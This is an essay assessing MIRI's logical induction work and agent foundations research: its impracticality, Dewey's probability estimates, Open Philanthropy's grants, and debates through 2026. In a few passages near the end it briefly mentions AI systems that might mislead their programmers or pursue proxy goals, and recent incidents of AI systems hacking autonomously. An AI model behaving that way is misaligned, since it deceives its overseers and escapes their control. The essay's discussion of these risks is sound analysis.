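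A better algorithm might improve on these numbers, but for any logical inductor, no program can take every theorem and every price below $1, such as 99 cents, and compute a day after which the theorem stays above that price. If a program could, we could find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so we eventually see a price that would be too low by then if φ were a theorem. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine whether every given sentence is a theorem.

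It may still be possible to limit how long a logical inductor's prices take to settle for narrower families of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the trade-off between how long the inductor runs each day and how quickly its prices settle.

"Logical Induction" gives no running time for its algorithm, because the time depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. But it would clearly be enormous. To keep a trader within its budget, the algorithm checks the trader's holdings in every plausible world. If those holdings involve 100 sentences with no known connection between them, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, worlds to check. The search for prices can be just as slow. With only ten sentences, and prices in steps of a tenth of a cent, there are about 10³⁰ possible price lists to try. The algorithm has to repeat all this each day.

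### What a usable version would need

Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this. They write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and call the running time "abysmal". They think logical induction should be compared with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They hope logical induction will offer a similar pattern for methods that respect logic. However, engineers may not have gotten the idea from Solomonoff, and premise 5 requires that the ideal helped them.

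A usable version would have to run on a real computer. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch one possible version that would cover a narrow subject, use only very fast traders, and find roughly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. The framework still works with weaker traders, but the market loses some of its good properties. They left open whether the result would learn logical patterns well.

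It would also need guarantees that apply by a given date. An engineer might want to know, for example, that after a day of computation on questions of a certain kind, at most one price in a hundred will be off by more than 10 cents. The paper has no theorem of this form.

Finally, a usable version would have to concentrate on the questions that affect a decision. There is no obvious way to direct a logical inductor to work on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that works on the conjecture and uses a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which other facts are likely to be relevant. The program would sometimes train the inductor further, when it calculated that this was the best use of its time. They describe these ideas as "purely speculative".

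No practical use of logical induction seems to have appeared by October 2026. Few people have tried to find one, so this is only moderate evidence that none can be found. But premise 5 is that an idealized solution brings a practical one nearer, and after ten years no working example supports it.

### Dewey's doubts about applicability

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Daniel Dewey (2017), then head of Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, described the research as a search for axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that such descriptions would apply to advanced AI.

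As far as Dewey knew, nobody had used a complete axiomatic description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction came closest to what MIRI wanted, but neither seemed to have been applicable. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough, and said that serious attempts were what would most likely make him more optimistic.

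Soares replied in the comments that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and backtracking search. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful basic theory. He argued that Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning, and that a good model of reasoning under logical uncertainty would probably be useful in a similar way.

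Bayes is the strongest of these examples. The axioms of probability completely describe one aspect of reasoning, so by Dewey's own definition they come close to the precedent he was looking for. Turing and Shannon fit less well because they showed what machines can compute and how a machine can search, but not how it should reason in general.

Dewey also thought it would be extremely difficult to relate the leading AI systems of the time to complete axiomatic descriptions. Researchers had tried, but he judged that their work had usually been less useful than other theory and experiments for understanding the systems people were building. He expected this problem to be worse if advanced AI arrived soon, because it would then probably resemble the machine learning of 2017. Much of his remaining hope for the theories depended on advanced AI looking quite different. The most capable systems in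 2026 are still neural networks trained on data, which weakens that hope.

A further worry was that an ideal method may need far too much computation to run, and a practical approximation may lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Dewey said he hadn't gathered any evidence on this, but there is some on both sides. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns to generate data such as images. Exact Bayesian inference would be too slow for it, so its designers train it on a quantity that is never higher than the one they care about, which keeps the approximation in a known relation to the ideal.

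More recent evidence supports Dewey. Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) studies an agent that plans using an approximation to a Solomonoff-style ideal predictor. The approximation may be excellent on average in training but badly wrong about rare situations. A planner tends to choose situations where its model is too optimistic, so the agent may end up in the rare situations its model gets wrong.

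Let w be the weight that the ideal predictor gives to the environment the agent is really in. Let η be the approximation's error in training, measured in bits, and let κ be the largest factor by which the agent's own behaviour makes any situation more likely than it was in training. The expected total of the squared errors in the agent's predictions is then at most

2 ln 2 × (log₂(1/w) + κη/w).

Suppose that w is 1/1,024 and η is 0.001. If the agent behaves as it did in training, κ is 1 and the limit is about 15. If it makes some situation 1,000 times more likely than in training, the limit rises to more than 1,400. The exact ideal predictor has a limit of about 7 in both cases. Suwandi also proves that infinitely many environments produce errors of roughly this size, so the penalty is real.

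However, the same paper shows when an approximation is good enough. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of entering a situation that its behaviour makes more than ten times as likely as it was in training. With the same training error, its estimate of how well a plan will turn out, on a scale from 0 to 1, is off by at most about 0.08. So a weaker guarantee still holds if training covers nearly all the situations the agent will reach. These results concern Solomonoff-style prediction, and nobody seems to have worked out anything similar for logical inductors. They also assume a known limit on the training error, which ordinary test scores don't establish.

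Dewey's remaining doubt was that even if a neural network can in theory be described as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, answered with a comparison from software engineering. When several processes share the same data, they can corrupt it by changing it at the same time, or wait for one another forever. Engineers use temporal logic to state exactly what they want to happen, for example that any process that asks for a resource will eventually get it. Such a model leaves out other parts of the design, like memory use and the user interface, but it makes the part it covers much easier to get right. Sotala suggested that MIRI's theories might similarly yield precise requirements for part of an AI system.

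This is a good reply to the complaint that complete descriptions don't fit real systems, because a partial description can still be useful. It works less well for neural networks, because researchers often can't tell which part of a network corresponds to a belief, whereas an engineer knows which part of a program records that a process is waiting. The comparison also shows that an asymptotic guarantee lacks a time limit. "Eventually" is enough to rule out waiting forever, but the designer of a car's brakes needs a limit and has to state it separately.

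### Reliability with unlimited computing

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, who had moved from MIRI's approach towards machine learning, raised a problem that would remain even with unlimited computing power. He argued that Solomonoff induction and logical inductors have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning, so MIRI would have to solve them too or find a different account of induction.

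All three methods select whatever has worked well so far, without examining how it works. A trader that has been right about a million ordinary questions will have a large fortune, which it may use to push the price to a very bad value on the first question of a new kind. It will then lose money and have less influence on later prices, but that correction comes too late if the question was whether an irreversible action is safe.

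Christiano thought the most promising remedies would apply to both kinds of system. Researchers could learn to look inside the hypotheses, train a system against an adversary that searches for its failures, or have the system act only when many different hypotheses agree. He took this as good news about how widely MIRI's work might apply, but also a reason to work on the shared difficulties before logical uncertainty or decision theory. Another commenter concluded instead that if Solomonoff induction has these problems, it is probably the wrong ideal, and theorists should look for a better one rather than patch it.

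Christiano's point is not an objection to idealizing itself. Soares's method removes the practical limits to see which problems remain, and reliability is one that remains, so by that test it deserved a high place on MIRI's agenda. But MIRI also preferred problems that other researchers wouldn't solve in the ordinary course of their work, and machine learning researchers already had their own reasons to work on reliability.

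### Chess and AIXI

Soares's favourite precedent, chess, supports premise 5 only in part. Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for any machine to search. But in the same paper he described how a machine could look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reaches by rules of thumb, such as counting nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Searching further generally makes such a machine play better, so better computers brought real programs closer to the ideal. By 1958 a program on an IBM computer could play a complete game, though badly. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

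That was 47 years after Shannon's paper, and 47 years after logical induction would be 2063. Much of the delay came from slow hardware, so a similar project today might go faster. For alignment, the delay matters less than which properties of the ideal procedure survived the approximation. Shannon's ideal procedure is guaranteed to play perfectly, but nobody could run it. The theory led to strong play by Deep Blue, but Deep Blue could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it had no such guarantee, and it lost a game in the match it won.

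AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is a less encouraging precedent. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, a version that can run. As Suwandi notes, it replaces AIXI's mixture of all possible programs with a mixture of context trees, which predict the next observation from the last few, and it plans by sampling possible futures at random. It learned small games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man. The programs that later mastered Go and a wide range of video games relied on deep neural networks and owed little to AIXI.

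Logical induction shares one advantage with Shannon's method. Its designers can reduce the number and speed of the traders, much as a chess programmer can reduce the depth of the search. If Soares is right that AIXI mostly combined familiar ideas, logical induction may also offer engineers more than AIXI did, because traders that look for inconsistencies in one another's combined predictions are a less familiar idea. But chess programs were already playing within ten years of Shannon's paper, while logical induction has nothing comparable, so its first decade looks more like AIXI's.

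### The demand for testable predictions

Dewey had suggested testing the theories on a real system such as AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go professionals in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo has to evaluate positions whose consequences it can't fully compute, which Dewey described as "really all about logical uncertainty". He wondered whether MIRI's theories could help explain how such systems fail. Nobody seems to have used logical induction for this.

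The issue came up again in August 2025 in the comments on Alex Altair's post *Agent foundations* (2025). Altair argued that agent foundations is not quite science, where a theory has to match observations, or mathematics, where axioms and theorems need not reflect anything in reality. Altair also found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to this kind of work. One commenter compared the field to string theory, which studies energies that no experiment can reach. The commenter thought that agent foundations similarly avoids testing by studying idealized superintelligent systems, and that it makes no testable predictions about present or near-future AI.

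A researcher in the field replied that the aim was to understand agency in general and find a theory that does make predictions about such systems. The critic asked for examples of these predictions. Another researcher answered that he had predicted large language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs without special training, as one would expect if they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, and that they apparently are. He also cited an experiment he hadn't yet looked into, and admitted that the connection was "very loose".

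*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) reports that experiment, which tested whether a model can learn something useful before it sees any real data. Random characters contain no patterns for a model to learn, so Bloem passed them through small neural networks with random weights, which produced text with meaningless but partly predictable patterns. He often fed the output through further random networks to add more structure. Then he trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next character in about 20 million such sequences of 512 characters each. The smaller models took five days to train on a single graphics processor.

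Bloem tested the models on unseen real text and code, including Wikipedia and Linux source code. All the models beat random guessing, which would score 8 bits per character (lower is better). On real data, they also clearly beat a simple statistical method that predicts each character from up to five before it, and larger models scored better than smaller ones. However, the models failed to beat the simple method on most of the artificial test sets. One of these consisted of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse, a rule that a perfect predictor would learn easily but the models did not learn.

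Bloem also trained one of the models further on Wikipedia or Linux code. It reached about the same final accuracy as a model trained from scratch, but with about a million fewer training sequences. That figure excludes the 20 million artificial sequences used in its earlier training, which would be worthwhile only if many later tasks could use it.

The experiment partly answers Dewey and the critic, because a training method inspired by an uncomputable ideal had measurable benefits. But the method's mathematical guarantee became very weak in practice. The proof relies on the chance that a random network carries out one step of a universal computer, and this chance is multiplied by itself for each further step. If it were one in a million, the chance of ten steps would be one in 10⁶⁰. Bloem calls the name "universal" a slight overstatement for what he ran.

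The experiment also doesn't test logical induction, and it made training faster, whereas Dewey wanted a precedent that revealed or fixed a fault in an AI system. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the theory. Bloem also tried data from a simulated universal computer with limited time and memory, which is closer to Solomonoff's ideal, but this seems to have worked less well than the random networks, at least on natural language. He suggests that the networks may run faster on graphics processors, or may happen to produce patterns more like ordinary text.

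## Whether solving this problem helps alignment

Premise 6 is that practical solutions to the agenda's problems would help people align advanced AI. Nobody can test this directly yet, because nobody has tried to align a smarter-than-human system. A reasonable substitute is to compare what well-informed outsiders thought before and after logical induction. Open Philanthropy is the best example, because it assessed MIRI's research three times in about a year and judged the quality of the work separately from its usefulness.

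### The 2016 review

The first assessment covered five papers, all earlier than *Logical Induction*. By Dewey's account, the reviewers were seven computer science professors, one graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers. Their comments suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other technical work. Open Philanthropy called this conclusion particularly tentative, and some of its advisers thought that versions of the agenda could have significant value if MIRI pursued them effectively.

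The review compared all the work it covered to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Cotton-Barratt, who knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, thought this was quite unfair. He said he would be ecstatic if a bright student, left alone to work on AI safety, came back with something like MIRI's results. He also suspected that the reviewers had judged how impressive the theorems were rather than how good the theory was.

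Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, disagreed and quoted from the reports. One outside reviewer found the underlying problem of how a reasoner with limited resources should assign probabilities very interesting, but couldn't see why the properties in the paper were the right ones to want. The reviewer also noted that the paper didn't discuss computational complexity. Cotton-Barratt then accepted that theory-building had been a significant concern of the review. So Soares's suggestion that the reviewers were looking for difficult proofs doesn't fully explain the poor marks.

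Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and gave three reasons for not recommending more. It was unconvinced that MIRI's approach was valuable relative to other research, it found it hard to evaluate the technical quality of the papers, and it worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

Gregory Lewis, the sceptical commenter on MIRI's fundraising appeal, had the same two worries about the research. He worried less that MIRI was working on the wrong problems, because AI risk is so poorly understood that trying a variety of approaches seems wise, and more that the work wasn't very good. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000, to go to a charity of the winner's choice, that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. Logical induction was already public by then, and Lewis had noticed the "buzz" about it, so he was betting that the result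 wouldn't be enough to improve the review.

### How Dewey arrived at 10%

Dewey published *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* in mid-2017, after logical induction and before Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI. He supposed that the research had reached a high level of maturity and asked how likely it would then be to significantly help people build aligned AI around the time when advanced AI of any kind becomes possible.

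This question assumes the mathematics succeeds. Solving one of the problems quickly makes the research more likely to reach maturity but doesn't change what the mature theory would be good for. A reader could therefore be very impressed by logical induction and still have no reason to change Dewey's figure.

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of MIRI's case, and he fell back on a simple one. In that version, some advanced systems will reach a point after which people can't intervene. If designers lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. They should therefore seek that account first. Dewey agreed that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic and that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying. He also thought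 that basic science had an outstanding record of finding important truths that nobody could have predicted.

He lowered his estimate to about 20% for two reasons. He doubted that the theories would apply to real systems, as discussed in the previous section, and few AI researchers strongly advocated the work, even among those who thought carefully about AI risk.

The lack of advocates could just mean that MIRI wrote in an unfamiliar style and stood outside academia. Dewey took this possibility seriously because he thought it explained the reception of MIRI's decision theory. He considered that work a very significant step forward for philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But he doubted that the same explanation applied to the rest of the agenda. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some found one paper novel and impressive. Academics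 had also taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to make an AI system accept correction.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, later objected that Dewey was deferring to the research taste of people who didn't yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. That is a fair criticism of relying on AI researchers in general. But Dewey gave the most weight to the opinion of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who he said understood the importance of alignment.

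The 20% figure also assumes that people do relatively little other alignment research. Dewey expected them to do more, and he was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising. His main example, which drew on Christiano's work, was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed. It wouldn't need a perfect understanding of human values, because even a vague one is enough to tell that people don't want it to kill them. It could also check with people in unfamiliar situations.

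If such methods work, less is left for agent foundations to do, and Dewey cut his estimate to around 10%. He gave no formula for this step. It is what one would get by supposing that other research has a 50% chance of making the theory unnecessary, whatever the theory's own merits:

0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.

One commenter thought the comparison was premature, since Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticize, and that many of the problems in his approach would eventually come up in MIRI's too.

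Dewey said that logical uncertainty, which logical induction addresses, might turn out to be necessary for making learned reasoning reliable. He thought this unlikely, but it was one of the main ways he could imagine the alternative depending on MIRI's work.

He also said that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about MIRI's agenda. People still disagree about whether such problems have appeared. In August 2026, one reader told Ngo that practical safety research had become surprisingly good in the past two or three years. Ngo called this view bizarre given all the recent incidents of AI systems hacking autonomously. Even if Ngo is right, Dewey's reasoning would only raise the estimate back towards 20%, because that figure already assumes little help from other research. A higher estimate would require evidence that the theories apply to real systems,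 or more support from researchers who had studied them.

A 10% chance of significantly helping to align advanced AI is still worth funding. Dewey was excited to support at least some of this research, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought it would be a mistake to give MIRI's views a very low probability, such as 1%, given how thoughtful its staff were. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

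### The $3.75 million grant

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years, seven and a half times the 2016 grant. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, published that November, this $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere.

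The main new evidence was the machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy said that this person was interested in AI safety, and that at least one of its close advisers and the machine learning community generally rated them as outstanding. It had never found anyone with comparable qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. Dewey had counted the lack of such advocates against MIRI, although he had said he didn't know how many it would take to change his mind.

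The grant is often cited as evidence that logical induction won over a sceptic. The result did win over Open Philanthropy, but much more on the quality of the research than on its usefulness. Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", although the case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable had become much more robust. MIRI accurately told its supporters that Open Philanthropy had updated favourably about MIRI's "technical output".

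A funder can give much more money without changing its mind about what a finished theory would be worth. Suppose it accepts Dewey's 10%, and logical induction raises its estimate of the chance that the agenda will reach maturity from 10% to 30%. (The last two figures are invented.) The chance that the agenda will both mature and help goes from

0.1 × 0.1 = 1% to 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%.

The research now looks three times as valuable, entirely because it looks more tractable. Open Philanthropy also had a reason unrelated to MIRI's results, which was that it had made several more AI safety grants since 2016 and so worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

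Most of the new evidence also came from one anonymous reviewer, so it is weaker than the size of the grant suggests. A reader who later asked Open Philanthropy about its criteria reported being told that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer expected logical induction to help with alignment or only admired the mathematics. Open Philanthropy said that it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone, and that MIRI's history and distinctive perspective also counted.

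Ngo thinks the grant was far too small. By his count, Open Philanthropy gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI in the same year, so MIRI received less than a tenth of the total. He argues that MIRI recognized the risks of advanced AI long before most people, that this was strong evidence of deep understanding, and that Open Philanthropy rewarded prestige instead. But an organization can recognize a danger early without knowing which mathematics will help prevent it, and the review of logical induction was evidence about MIRI's mathematics.

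The grant won Shulman the bet. Lewis declared himself "wiser, albeit poorer", and Shulman had him send the $1,000 to MIRI. Lewis took some comfort that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than he had supposed. His loss mainly concerned the question that worried him more, whether the research was any good, and left open his other question, whether it was likely to reduce the risk.

### Understanding in general or preventing a particular failure

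Some of the disagreement about usefulness comes from MIRI's unusual reason for studying logical uncertainty. Soares told Dewey that MIRI didn't have a specific accident in mind that would happen if engineers failed to understand it. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with both logical and empirical uncertainty, and that people need a broad understanding of how such a system reasons to make sure it is working towards its operators' goals. He expected designers who understood only empirical uncertainty to rely more on guesswork and trial and error in key decisions.

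Dewey found this confusing. In the same reply, Soares had said that MIRI often focused on categories of failure that were easy to foresee, and then gave logical uncertainty as an example. To Dewey, logical uncertainty looked like a case where MIRI was explicitly not using concrete failures to decide what to work on. That had been his impression of the whole agenda before he read the reply.

A further comment from MIRI's side tried to reconcile the two statements. MIRI did expect certain kinds of failure. For example, a system might pursue a measure that matches its makers' goals while the system is weak but not once it is powerful, or it might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. But MIRI hoped that better basic theory would help with many failures at once, much as a better knowledge of anatomy helps surgeons with operations that nobody had in mind when studying it. It therefore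 didn't assign one research problem to each failure.

This position is coherent, but it makes premise 6 hard to check. If MIRI had said that a system without a theory of logical uncertainty would fail in a certain way, people could have looked for that failure in existing systems or built a small system that showed it. They have much less to look for when the promise is general understanding. Soares recognized part of the difficulty in 2016, when he said it had been a mistake to let his early discussions with Dewey focus on which specific failures MIRI's research would prevent. He thought that question was a poor test of whether research would matter in the long run.

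Soares's analogy was the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the text's length at the start. A program that copies text without checking its length can overwrite data outside the space set aside for the copy, and attackers still exploit this decades later. Soares expected AI designers to face similar choices, which seem small at the time but make a system extremely difficult to align.

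The example shows that small early choices can cause a lot of harm and be hard to reverse, but not that deeper theory is the way to avoid them. Programmers already knew how to store a string's length, and BCPL, an ancestor of C, did so. The designers of C needed more foresight about how people would use and attack C programs. The analogy would fit logical uncertainty better if the vulnerable choice had looked right until somebody proved a theorem showing it was wrong.

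Soares also described the danger less starkly than Dewey had. He expected most serious flaws in an advanced system to stop it from working at all, or to make it misaligned in a way that its developers could easily see. In the second case, the likely problem is that the developers would have no idea how to fix the flaw in a reasonable time. This is probably the strongest reason for wanting a general theory, since it doesn't require anyone to guess the flaw in advance.

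### Realism about rationality

A general theory can help in this way only if one exists. In 2018 Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, as motion does. In the debate that followed, he contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can calculate with it exactly. Fitness is real and useful to biologists, but it depends on many details of an organism and its surroundings, and no short formula captures it. Agent foundations could find the laws of rationality if rationality is like momentum, but if it is like fitness, the field may produce elegant theorems about something that real minds only loosely resemble.

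Issa Rice tried in 2020 to work out what the two sides were disagreeing about. He described three different cases for MIRI's research:

- It could make people less confused about reasoning, so that they notice and avoid more mistakes, even if no exact theory ever emerges.
- It could produce a theory exact enough for people to build an agent from the ground up and understand why it works.
- It could produce a theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent, including one that somebody else has trained by other methods.

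Rice thought that MIRI mostly believed in the first two. He and David Manheim developed the post into a 2022 paper, which added the possibility that the research would be useful incidentally. Realism about rationality matters most for building and predicting agents, because both need an exact theory. Someone who rejects realism can still hope to become less confused.

Rohin Shah, a critic of the agenda, doubted that reducing confusion would be enough. He argued that people can use an inexact theory only for things it describes directly, because the errors grow with each step. MIRI's theories are at least two steps from their target, since they would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to produce advanced AI. But Shah thought it had been important to clear up confusions about advanced AI itself, such as the idea that people could always unplug it.

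Another reader answered that exactness matters less than knowing how wrong a theory is. For example, economists still assume rational agents because they can begin to estimate the error, and because they can't build a better account of human psychology into a model of a whole market. This seems a better test than Shah's, but logical induction doesn't pass it yet because it lacks error limits like Suwandi's.

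Logical induction helps most by reducing confusion. Before 2016 it was unclear which properties a limited reasoner could have together, and much of that is now clear. It helps less with building an agent, because it covers only beliefs and runs far too slowly. It currently offers almost nothing for predicting the behavior of systems other people build. Its theorems apply to anything that meets the logical induction criterion, but nobody knows how to tell whether a trained neural network comes close to meeting it.

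One commenter said that predicting arbitrary agents was nonetheless the main aim of their own work. Another thought it was too ambitious because of Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has some interesting property, such as never giving a certain output. Such a theory would therefore have to restrict how people design the agents it covers.

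The same commenter suggested a more modest way for exact theory to help. Q-learning is a trial-and-error learning method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation, and mathematicians have proved that it finds the best actions under certain conditions. The table is too large for most real tasks, so engineers replaced it with a neural network. The resulting method, deep Q-learning, had no known guarantee of that kind, but its designers modelled it on one that did. Alignment researchers might similarly prove that an impractical system is aligned and then build a practical one that resembles it. Shah was more optimistic about this plan because it concerned the AI system that people would eventually build, but he still couldn't see how MIRI's work contributed to it directly.

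### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Nearly a decade after the result, people who admire logical induction still disagree about whether it matters for alignment. In the 2025 discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor's essay arguing that people who fear AI have accelerated it, one commenter called logical induction a "genius technical insight in general". But the commenter thought it had little value for alignment, about as much as random philosophy, and expected most people to disagree.

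The commenter who had called for a much larger research effort disagreed. This person argued that Garrabrant's work had solved or helped to solve parts of the problems that people originally considered critical to alignment, and that perhaps only Christiano had done more. The commenter conceded that the work didn't align an advanced AI system, but said that complaining about that now looked like "moving the goalposts".

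Supporters and critics of logical induction were measuring it against different goals. It was a major success by the standard of MIRI's 2014 agenda, and dismissing it for leaving other problems unsolved would be unfair. But the agenda was a means to alignment, so people could always ask whether its problems were the right ones. A critic who concludes that these were the wrong problems isn't changing the standard unfairly, unless they accepted in 2014 that a theory of logical uncertainty was necessary and changed their mind only after seeing one.

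A similar argument began in August 2026 under Ngo's retrospective on the past decade of alignment research. Ngo had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, but he began working on it around 2024. In the retrospective, he called it the only part of alignment research that consistently aimed at deep scientific understanding. A reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so every such theory has to make wildly unrealistic assumptions. The reader said that studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant.

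Ngo replied that people could have said the same about physics before Newton, life before Darwin and mathematical reasoning before Turing. He argued that the greatest theories are so simple that almost nobody can imagine them beforehand. In his view, a subject that is really messy looks much like one that nobody understands yet to the people studying it, and assuming the mess was real would have been a terrible bet in many fields, though he admitted not in all of them.

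This is a good argument against being confident that no simple theory exists. It is weaker as evidence that one does because, like Soares's history of chess and computing, it draws only on subjects where somebody succeeded. The argument's three examples also differ in how much control the theory gave people. Newton's laws let an engineer calculate where a cannonball will land. Darwin's theory explains why species change, but it doesn't let a biologist calculate what a particular species will become, and Ngo had once used fitness as an example of a concept with no exact formula. Turing's account of computation led to proofs that no method can predict the behaviour of all programs. A simple theory of intelligence could therefore be true and profound without letting engineers determine whether a particular system is safe.

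An early contributor to agent foundations, whom the paper on Löbian cooperation credits with its main result, was blunter. They didn't think the field had much connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are now developing. They described it as "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy, and said they had "a bit of allergy to overselling". This is one person's view, but it carries some weight because a contributor to one of the field's best-known results has more reason than most to overstate the field's importance.

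Ngo's case for agent foundations depends less on the field's results than on the record of the alternatives. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of continuing mistakes, which includes alignment research that closely resembles work to make AI more capable. He thinks agent foundations is safer to promote because scientific understanding helps alignment more than it speeds up AI. Several readers questioned this. One argued that science has wider uses than engineering and so could accelerate AI even more, and another asked for an example of an insight that would help with alignment but not with capabilities. Ngo said he had intuitions about why the difference exists but still had to bridge a "deep gap" in the argument. Soares didn't rely on such a difference in 2015, when he accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI sooner.
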